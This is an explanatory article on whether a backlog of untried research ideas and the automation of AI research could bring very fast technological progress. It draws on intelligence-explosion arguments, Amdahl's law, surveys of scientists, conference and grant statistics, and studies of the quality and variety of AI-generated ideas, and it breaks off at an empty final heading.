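# Whether a surplus of research ideas and the automation of AI research could bring very fast technological progress

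## What is the argument from a surplus of research ideas?

The argument from a surplus of research ideas describes one way artificial intelligence (AI) could bring very fast technological progress. Researchers often complain that they have more ideas worth trying than time to try them. If AI systems could try those ideas, research would speed up. AI research would probably speed up first, because the companies that build AI systems know that work best and can use their own products on it. Faster AI research would then produce systems that could speed up everything else.

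No known text sets out the whole of this. Different people stated the parts over more than sixty years, for different purposes. Put in order, the parts make five premises:

1. Ideas for research arrive faster than people can carry them out.
2. That surplus makes it worthwhile to automate implementation, which is the work of turning an idea into a result: writing code, preparing data, running experiments and fixing faults.
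3. AI systems become able to do this work, and in time the rest of AI research as well.
4. The automated research improves the AI systems that do it, so that each round of research is better or faster than the last.
5. The resulting progress spreads from AI to technology in general.

The condition in premise 1 can be called research saturation. AI researchers mostly use "saturation" to describe benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so near the top that the remaining errors may lie in the test itself. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Clark, gives the example of SWE-Bench, a test made of real faults in published software, on which the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. A saturated benchmark is evidence about what AI systems can do, which bears on premise 3, but not about how many untried ideas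 a laboratory has. Research saturation also does not mean that a field has used up its ideas, which would be nearly the opposite condition.

### Where the parts come from

The feedback loop is the oldest part of the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician and early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". His better-known 1965 version, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would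 leave human intelligence far behind.

Good defines his machine as better than everyone at everything, including chemistry and engineering, so progress in other technology follows almost directly from the definition. Today's version of the argument makes a much weaker assumption, that AI systems can do some of the tasks in AI research. This is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether the loop of AI improving AI would keep going, and whether skill at AI research would carry over to other fields.

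The claim about a surplus is much more recent, and a vivid version of it comes from an internet forum. One commenter described the published literature of computer science and neuroscience as full of loose threads, and called the stock of untested innovations an "innovation overhang". An automated researcher could take two existing papers, find a plausible hypothesis that combines them, write the code and run the test. The commenter thought that most attempts would fail, but that enough would succeed for automated researchers to make a lot of progress without any new concepts. Another participant objected that computing power ("compute") already limited progress more than ideas did, since researchers at the big laboratories could easily put all of it to good use.

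A different objection came up in the discussion around *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a forum essay on AI research and development (R&D). Many published ideas that looked promising in small experiments brought no gain, or did harm, at larger scale and in combination with what a company already had. The surplus contains many untested combinations, but only trials at or near the size of a large modern system would show how many of them still work there.

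People inside the companies also report a surplus. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend: "We have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them." Their opening paragraph gives this as the reason for building AI agents that propose and test ideas, explicitly linking premise 1 to premise 2. This is one team's account of one field, without a count of the untried directions, but the team had the problem itself and spent money on it.

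Clark's essay extends the reasoning to full automation. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company where Wen and colleagues did their work, though the essay draws mainly on public information. Clark thinks AI advances mostly through unglamorous engineering. Researchers take a system that works, train a larger one, see what breaks, fix it and repeat the process. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. An AI system that never had such an idea could still take over most of the labour.

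Clark cites test results as evidence that machines are taking over this work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which AI systems succeed half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the training code of a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. AI systems did less well on a harder test, in which they further train small models to score higher on benchmarks. The best systems got 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that researchers at the companies had made.

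From this evidence, Clark put the chance that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) will train its own successor with no people involved at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. Clark gave the earlier date a lower chance because AI research seems to need some creativity, and AI systems had not yet shown much. Part of the evidence for this was a Google model that had worked on around 700 open mathematical problems and produced 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians in charge found interesting. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems, so that reservation is weaker than it was in May. If 2028 passes without full automation, Clark would conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency. Clark does not use a surplus of ideas as an argument in the essay.

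Forethought, a research organisation, has restated the last two premises in current terms. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers automated researchers that improve only AI software, through better network designs, training methods and data, so progress would not have to wait for more chips to be made. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, extends the argument to technology in general, arguing that AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development.

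### Research as a chain

Whether a surplus of ideas leads to faster progress depends on what happens to an idea after somebody has it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A slightly finer division helps here, because proposing an idea and selecting it from a hundred others are different jobs. After an idea is proposed and selected, people implement it, run the experiment on a cluster of computers, check the result, and adopt the idea in the next system or drop it.

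A hypothetical laboratory comes up with 100 research ideas a month, but has only enough staff to implement 20 and enough compute to run 40. It therefore tries 20, and the other 80 join the backlog. Staff time is what economists call the binding constraint, the input that would speed up the work most if increased.

If AI systems take over implementation, working code for all 100 ideas is ready every month, but the laboratory has only enough compute to test 40. Its trials therefore double from 20 a month instead of increasing fivefold. The backlog still grows by 60 ideas a month, and making coding even easier would not slow that growth. Testing every idea would take two and a half times as much compute, and someone would have to check 100 results a month instead of the original 20.

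Skill at choosing which ideas to test, which researchers call research taste, can matter more than automating implementation. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, 10 of which would work, and can test 20 a month, or 40 with automation. If it picks blindly, it finds about 2 good ideas a month before automation and about 4 after it. With perfect judgement, it would find all 10 with its original staff and 20 trials. Nobody has perfect judgement, but in this example it would increase the number of good ideas found fivefold, while automated implementation would only double it.

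Recent work on automated research supports both halves of the example. *AIM* (2026), a paper on managing ideas in automated research, reports that proposing an idea takes few resources compared with implementing and checking it to get reliable evidence. Testing every plausible idea is generally infeasible, so a system has to choose which ones to explore first. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly said that AI systems can easily generate many ideas, and that the hard part is telling the good from the bad. One interviewee thought that most ideas are mediocre and a small minority matter a great deal. If so, choosing ideas blindly is even more wasteful than it appears above.

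So far, automation has mainly affected the middle of the research process. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites OpenAI's own report that its "automated research intern" works on well-defined tasks under human direction and does very little high-level planning. The forum essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists time-consuming research tasks that AI companies already know how to train AI to do, such as turning instructions into code, looking for bugs, and monitoring experiments and flagging problems. A laboratory that automates these tasks shortens the wait between having an idea and learning whether it works, even if its AI systems never produce a good idea.

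### Amdahl's law and the reply to it

How much shorter the wait gets is a matter of arithmetic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster while the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Picture a research project of 100 days, of which coding takes 60 and everything else takes 40: thinking, waiting for experiments, puzzling over the results. Make the coding ten times faster and it takes 6 days. The project now takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Make the coding instantaneous and 40 days remain, so the speed-up never exceeds 2.5 times. To make the whole project ten times faster, automation would have to cover at least 90% of the work, and at exactly 90% the automated part would have to take no time at all.

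*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes one future for AI research that follows directly from this. The paper reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. In its "Amdahl's law model", AI systems write the code and run the experiments, but cannot come up with whole new research programmes or operate data centres. Those remaining activities limit how fast research can go, so it gets somewhat faster and people stay closely involved.

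The usual reply is that the law applies to a fixed project, but when code becomes easy to produce, researchers will take on work that used to be too laborious to consider. A participant in the same workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, was using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. He would not have attempted this before, and none of his earlier projects had become faster.

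Computer scientists use Gustafson's law to calculate the speedup in this case. If the researcher in the example still works for 100 days and spends 60 of them on coding, those 60 days now produce what used to take 600. Together with the 40 days of other work, the researcher completes what used to take 640 days. This is a speedup of 6.4 times, compared with 2.2 times under Amdahl's law.

The larger figure needs care because it counts labour, and a project with ten times as much code seldom yields ten times as many findings, especially if every extra experiment needs compute that the laboratory does not have. The shares can also move the other way. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI systems cannot yet do. Wen and colleagues see something similar in their own field, where the main difficulty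 is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measurements that show whether an automated researcher has succeeded. The true effect of fast, cheap coding could therefore fall below 2.2 if compute runs short, or well above it if the newly practical projects are good ones, and the increase in coding speed alone is not enough to determine which.

### Which premises can fail

Each premise can be false while others hold, and the surplus is also open to dispute. Many economists think good ideas are running out. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which challenges this view, describes a 2020 finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that productivity in many sectors had kept growing at its old rate only while the number of researchers rose sharply. A field can still have a surplus of ideas as good ones become rarer. For example, it might produce 100 candidates a month, of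 which 10 are worth having in one decade and 1 in the next. Premise 1 would hold in both decades, but trying every idea would bring less benefit in the second.

Premise 2 fails wherever something other than implementation is the main limit on progress, as in the imaginary laboratory once coding takes little effort. Premise 3 fails if AI systems master the engineering but not the judgement. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research in levels, from engineering at the bottom through experiments and ideas to strategy at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they say evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation.

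The loop in premise 4 could start and then gradually stop. Toner and colleagues call this the "fizzle", in which AI systems do more and more of the research, but each round of effort produces too little improvement to drive the next. One possible cause is duplication. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team. A million automated researchers would therefore help only to the extent that their work can be divided into different useful tasks.

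The conclusion depends more on some premises than on others. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks each premise is 80% likely given those before it. The probability that all five are true is then about 33%. But that is not the reader's probability of very fast technological progress, because the first two premises supply a motive for automating research, and AI companies have other motives. One is cost, since an hour of work by one of Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22. Competition is a stronger one. Fist and Khan write in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that the leading companies are racing to automate AI research, and Toner and colleagues expect rivalry to keep them going even if they dislike the effects. Clark mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research. If companies will have a motive anyway, the argument needs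 only the last three premises, which at 80% each have a combined probability of about 51%.

A surplus of ideas still helps the argument by giving automated implementation something to work on, though this is not quite the role premise 2 suggests. Without a backlog, AI systems that code brilliantly but have poor ideas would soon run out of things to test, and research would speed up only as far as people could think of more. A large backlog of good ideas could let the same systems keep a laboratory busy for years. The surplus therefore matters most while AI systems can carry out research but cannot yet direct it. Once they can propose and select ideas as well as people do, the size of the human backlog hardly matters.

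Premise 5 extends the argument from AI to technology in general. Faster AI progress means that AI systems improve more quickly on whatever measures researchers use, while faster technological progress means that new drugs, materials, machines and sources of energy come into use more quickly. Participants in the workshop disagreed about how closely the second would follow from the first. Some found it self-evident that a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected each new field to need its own costly data and slow rounds of trial and error, so that large effects outside the AI companies would lag behind automation inside them. Clark expects large productivity gains wherever AI is used, but he allows for a similar delay by extending Amdahl's law to the whole economy. For example, drug trials run at the speed of the physical world, however quickly somebody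 designs the drug.

AI systems could also speed up technology by working directly on fields such as chemistry or medicine, without first accelerating AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses the tendency of research to get harder over time, raises the possibility that if artificial researchers are cheap to run, multiplying their number by 20 could be easier and faster than expanding a human workforce, and that the gain could far outweigh the growing difficulty in every field. The forum essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* forecasts that AI research will advance fairly steadily, because AI companies are always looking for ways to speed up their own researchers and adopt each gain as it becomes available. Less lucrative fields would get little of that attention until AI research has been automated, and their automation could then come in a rush.

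## Are there more research ideas than people can try?

Premise 1 is that research ideas arrive faster than people can carry them out. One team's remark about its own field and a forum comment are weak evidence for this, but a September 2026 survey is stronger evidence. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that about 41% of the scientists they surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one.

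### What scientists report

Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, ran the project with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific AI models, and a survey of 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, which produced the backlog figures. Nearly half of the respondents used AI every day. Those who saved time overall saved an average of just under seven hours a week, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), and scientists mostly put that time back into research.

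Scientists are falling further behind with their ideas even though AI saves them most of a working day every week, probably because it saves time at some stages of research and not at others. Language models help with analysis, code and manuscripts, but they do not grow cells or run a telescope. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

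A biologist who has 10 hypotheses a year and tests 8 of them adds 2 to the backlog each year. If AI raises those numbers to 20 and 12, the biologist tests 50% more hypotheses, but the backlog grows by 8 a year. So a backlog can grow faster even while research speeds up.

The biologist's case also reverses the argument's order of events. Premise 2 treats the surplus as a reason to automate research, but here partly automating research created much of the surplus. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT and found one way this could happen. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture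 Machines* (2026) anticipates a wave of AI-generated ideas and calls their validation the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If these accounts are right, AI keeps adding ideas to the backlog, whether or not those ideas are any good, so automated researchers would not be working through a fixed stock.

The survey supports premise 1, though loosely. The project recruited scientists through online panels, so it may over-represent frequent AI users, who probably also have the most new hypotheses. The backlog figures show whether a scientist's list grew or shrank, but not by how much, so a list that went from two hypotheses to three counts the same as one that went from 20 to 200. About a third of the sample reported neither growth nor shrinkage. Mihai Codreanu, one of the project's leaders, said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the project did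 not examine how good the waiting hypotheses were. He suspected that many were worth considering, since scientists had bothered to put them in the queue.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI research. A chemist may have to wait for equipment and people to operate it before testing an idea, and code cannot shorten that wait. Codreanu pointed out to Gamble that researchers in computational fields can go from hypothesis to result entirely on a computer, although they still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks. An AI laboratory might therefore work through its backlog of ideas faster than a chemist could, unless it runs short of computing power.

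### Why counts of papers are weak evidence

Conference submissions are easier to count than ideas, and machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) started with 67 submissions and received about 60,000 for its 2027 meeting. Hiemstra (2026), a critic of the trend, posted the latter figure with a screenshot saying that it exceeded the total for all previous years, 2013 to 2026. Submissions to NeurIPS, another main conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). For ICML, the third main conference, *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) cites an analysis of 24,661 submissions in 2026, which may not be all of them.

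These numbers provide little evidence about premise 1, because papers normally report ideas that somebody has already tried, and the premise concerns ideas that nobody has tried yet. If anything, a rise in honest, substantial papers would show that people were carrying out more of their ideas than before, but the backlog of untried ideas could still be growing or shrinking. Adding up the three conferences' totals would not help, because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference, and the same idea may be counted two or three times. The counts also miss whatever AI companies try in private.

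Papers have also become much easier to write. The repository arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period. More papers do not necessarily mean more ideas, however. *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some of the increase came from researchers who split one study into several papers, and that a small number of people submitted many poor ones. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) recounts that an arXiv editor told *Science* about a four-page manuscript with fifty subsections, some of which had no text. From October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

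Even when papers are competent, their number can grow faster than the number of ideas in them. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* cites a *Nature* study of 41 million natural science papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, which could account for some of the threefold difference. The narrowing is harder to dismiss, and it affects the size of the surplus. If ten laboratories each have 80 untried ideas, the field has 800 if all the ideas are different, but only 80 if every laboratory has the same list. Scientists who ask the same few AI models what to investigate might well end up with similar lists.

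Grant applications come closer to measuring a backlog, since they describe research that people want to do and have not yet done. The European Research Council, which funds research that scientists propose themselves, received 7,710 proposals for its 2027 grants to early-career researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* puts the increase at 60.4% in a year. The budget of €594 million should pay for about one proposal in 20, so funding them all would take around €12 billion. Part of the increase came from wider eligibility rules and from AI making proposals easier to write. But even before the latest jump, the council had far more proposals than it could fund. The figures don't show how much Europe loses by leaving the other 19 in 20 unfunded, which depends on how well the council's panels choose.

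### When a backlog has value

Choosing which experiments to run may already be harder than running them. Annalisa Pawlosky works on Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. She told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing them.

Suppose again that a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and enough time to try 20. If it picks at random and finds 2 good ones, the 80 untried ideas include the other 8, so each is as likely to work as the ones the team tried. Anyone who could work through this backlog would find four times as many good ideas as the team did.

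If the team ranks its ideas perfectly, the 80 it leaves untried are worthless, and an automated researcher that tested all of them would find nothing useful. The team might still sincerely say that it has 80 ideas it lacks the time to try.

Real teams fall somewhere between. In the middle row of this table, the team's 20 favourites include 6 of the 10 good ideas.

| How the team selects | Good ideas found in 20 trials | Good ideas left among the other 80 | Chance that an untried idea works |
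|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 8 | 1 in 10 |
| With some skill | 6 | 4 | 1 in 20 |
| Perfectly | 10 | 0 | none |

The backlog has 80 ideas in every row, so its value can't be judged from its size. Premise 1, in the form the argument needs, therefore depends on how well people choose which ideas to try. This is slightly awkward for the argument, because the better researchers are at choosing, the less there is to gain from trying the ideas they passed over.

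The cost of a trial matters too. The team with some skill needs a little over 3 trials to find each good idea among its favourites, but 20 to find each one in the backlog, so at the old cost it might sensibly leave the backlog alone. If automation makes every trial ten times cheaper, 20 trials cost what 2 used to, and finding a good idea in the backlog costs less than finding one among the favourites did before. Backlog ideas that were not worth testing then become worth testing.

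That calculation assumes that the whole cost of a trial falls. If half of that cost is compute, and automation makes only the other half ten times cheaper, a trial still costs 55% of what it did. Finding a good idea in the backlog then costs as much as 11 trials did before automation, more than three times what it cost to find one among the favourites. A laboratory with many cheap, small experiments to run would still gain a good deal from its backlog, but one whose ideas need large training runs might not.

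Scientists may leave good ideas untried because they choose projects partly with their careers in mind. An idea that will probably yield a paper within a year is safer than one that might change the field. Persuasion cites a Pew survey in which 69% of members of a large American scientific association said that the focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. About half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI was encouraging safer projects in their own work. If scientists favor safe projects, the untried ideas may fail more often but matter more when they succeed. In the middle row of the table, the team found 6 good ideas and 4 remain in the backlog. If each of those 4 is worth ten times as much as each of the 6, most of the value is still in the backlog.

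There are also reasons to doubt that AI research has a large surplus of good ideas. Ideas that look promising in small experiments often bring no improvement at full scale, so a backlog of them can look much better than it is. AI companies, unlike young academics facing a tenure review, make money from finding out which ideas improve their systems, so they have a strong reason to choose well. A surplus in university science is therefore more plausible than an equally valuable one inside a leading AI company, at least until somebody tests a random sample of the ideas that such a company has set aside. Such a test would be better evidence than any survey of how many ideas people think they have.

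### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have a long-running dispute that bears on whether the good ideas in the example will stay at 10 in 100. The 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, the best-known evidence that research is getting harder, starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It measures the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the number of researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved.

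Chips are their most striking case. For decades the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate, a drop of slightly more than four halvings. In absolute terms, a modern chip researcher adds far more transistors than a predecessor did. The decline appears because Bloom and colleagues measure proportional improvement, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as much as going from a billion to two billion.

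This does not by itself contradict premise 1, because the method does not measure untried ideas. Suppose productivity has fallen eighteenfold at two chip laboratories. In the first, promising designs wait in a queue because each test now takes 18 times as much work. In the second, tests are as easy as ever, but people need 18 times as long to think of anything worth testing. The identity gives the same result for both, although only the first has a surplus of ideas. Automated implementation would help the first enormously but the second little, because thinking of ideas there would take about as long as before.

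Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, divide the process differently. They use patents to measure ideas, and ask separately how much research it takes to get a patent and how much growth goes with patenting. By this measure, firms have not been running out of ideas. In the record they built of patenting by all US firms over 45 years, patents per unit of research input went up. They also estimated the percentage by which patents rise when research input rises by 1% (the elasticity), and found it flat or rising.

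They also find that firms whose patents grow faster still have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has stayed fairly steady. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has declined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm whose patents grew by 5% a year used to raise its productivity by 3% a year and now raises it by 2%. If it speeds up its patenting, it can still expect about as much extra growth as before, but from a lower starting point. So more research would still help, but something other than a shortage of patentable ideas is holding growth down. Asterisk suggests a related explanation, that ideas have become harder to sell.

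If Fort and colleagues are right, the exhaustion of ideas is less of a threat to premise 1, and the difficulty shifts towards premise 5, the spread of progress to the wider economy. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. A firm may patent a trivial variation, or file several patents where it once filed one, for legal reasons unrelated to discovery. Patents, like papers, also record ideas that somebody has already worked out, so they do not show a backlog of untried ideas either.

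Weak sales or slow adoption cannot easily explain the chip figures either, because transistor density measures technical progress whether or not anyone makes money from denser chips. Bloom and colleagues' result for chips could therefore hold even if Fort and colleagues are right about the average American firm. Research may have become much harder in one old, heavily researched field while firms as a whole kept finding new things to patent, some of them in fields that barely existed when the record began.

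Part of the apparent decline may also come from less able researchers rather than from ideas getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* quotes a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that as the US research sector expanded, it took in less able people, which lowered average researcher ability by between 37% and 53%. If the same happened in chip research, which their national figure does not establish, 18 times as many researchers would amount to between 8 and 11 times as much talent, and the decline would be smaller but still large. This matters for the argument about AI because copies of a capable AI system would not get less able as their number grew.

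*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short forum essay, points out that ideas can get harder to find while people also get better at finding them. It adds that growth has mostly accelerated over history, so the ability to find ideas has generally improved faster than the difficulty has increased. The slowdown of the last fifty years would then be an exception. That is a reasonable reading of the long record, but it doesn't guarantee that the same will hold in any particular field. In chips, for example, research effort has had to rise steeply just to keep up the pace of progress. Whether automated researchers could improve faster than ideas in their own field get harder to find is a question for growth models.

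The same sort of measurement is difficult for AI research, as a rough attempt with the NeurIPS figures shows. Submissions there rose about 2.3 times between 2020 and 2025, or around 18% a year. If they are a fair stand-in for research effort, each unit of effort produced less progress by the end of the period unless AI was improving 2.3 times as fast in 2025 as in 2020. Some measures of AI ability might show that much acceleration, but laboratories were also training their systems with far more compute, and under Bloom and colleagues' identity, everything the extra chips achieved would be attributed to the researchers. Also, once AI can write a large part of a paper, the number of submissions is no longer a usable measure of how hard people have worked, let alone of how many good ideas they had.

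## Are AI-generated ideas good once someone carries them out?

AI systems can write research ideas even more easily than papers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff working with the company's most capable models now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. The larger backlog speeds up research only if some of the additions are good and somebody can find them.

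Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, 10 of them good, and can test 20 a month. If it picks ideas at random, it finds about two good ones a month. Then an AI system adds 900 ideas, 9 of them good. The laboratory now has nearly twice as many good ideas, but its list is ten times as long, so it finds a good one only about every two and a half months.

A laboratory could keep an AI system's extra ideas from slowing its research by testing its own researchers' ideas first. But if the AI system's ideas look better on paper than they are, people will test those instead, and research will slow down.

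### What happened when experts tested the ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared AI ideas with experts' ideas before anyone carried them out. They worked with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote ideas of their own, and others judged human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The judges rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the experts'.

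*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an AI system that drafted 4,000 short ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, so a raw count would have overstated the number of distinct ideas about twentyfold.

The same team then tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study, assigned at random within the topics they chose. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from an AI agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they handed in their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts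 reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after somebody carried out the ideas:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
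| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, significantly more than the human ideas did. Neither group did very well, and the AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on all four measures, but with only 43 projects those final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas were worse than they had looked, but weaker evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

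In the first round, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. In the second round they could see results, and they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements, and methods that did hardly better than a much simpler one. Some AI ideas had also excited reviewers partly because they included impractical experiments, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. In six projects the researchers replaced such human ratings with automatic ones, but the overall result was the same when Si and colleagues left those projects out. Scores from the two rounds were in most cases only weakly correlated, which suggests that reading a backlog of untested ideas is an unreliable way to rank them.

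The study covered only prompting techniques (ways of wording instructions to a language model), so it offers little evidence about ideas for training methods or network designs. The people carrying out human ideas also worked about 19 hours longer on average, which may have helped their projects. Most importantly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old.

A small test from October 2026 gives a better picture of current models. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to read seven recent NLP papers and propose small experiments that would show whether a new direction was worth pursuing. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the models had ranked last. Three AI auditors judged 194 of them (47%) to be sound, valuable and new.

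That is far better than the imaginary laboratory's 1 in 100, but the standard was lower, since a worthwhile small experiment need not lead to a better AI system. Many of the proposals were also fairly obvious. About 44% matched follow-up experiments that the models had listed from the papers alone. Only 73 of the 415 both met the auditors' standard and went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious. Two of the three auditors were among the six models under test, so a human panel might have been stricter.

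### How varied are the ideas?

For one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. If this is typical, a hundred AI researchers might have only a few more ideas than a single AI researcher.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured this kind of repetition in 37,802 AI-generated ideas. They grouped papers from three large machine learning conferences into 19 research areas by shared references. They then repeatedly gave AI systems five related papers and asked for a new idea. The systems ranged from a single request to a group of agents playing different roles, and each ran on six openly available models.

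To compare the ideas, Tang and Yang used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. AI ideas in the same research area had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for human papers. These numbers have no natural unit, so they don't show how many ideas went missing. A second measure is a little easier to picture: the AI ideas were about a quarter closer to the centre of their research area than the human papers were.

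Using several models added little variety, because ideas from different models were nearly as similar to each other as ideas from the same model. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were. Some of this difference may come from the set-up, because a researcher who cites a paper has usually read many others and spent months on the project. Embeddings also respond to wording, so a shared writing style could make AI ideas look more alike than they are.

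The largest of the six models had 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so none was close to the most capable models. A later version of the study covers 12 scientific fields and includes GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Unlike the weaker models' ideas, its ideas fell in parts of the literature that attract about as many citations as later human work. But they still covered a narrower range than people's ideas did. This suggests that as models get better, the quality of their ideas may improve sooner than the variety, although GPT-5.4 is only one model and is no longer new.

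Generating more ideas does not seem to solve the problem either. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals overlapped with the human papers only 18% as much as the human papers overlapped with each other. The agents were much better at naming the problems people went on to study than the methods they used. When the team generated up to 17 times as many proposals, the overlap rose only a little and then levelled off.

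An AI proposal that matches no human paper could be an opportunity that researchers overlooked. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to judge a sample of AI proposals and human papers without being told which were AI-generated. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for human papers that matched no proposal, so most of these proposals seem to have been weaker ideas. However, the reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, which may have influenced their scores, and most of the models used were small or cheap.

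### Can models tell which ideas will work?

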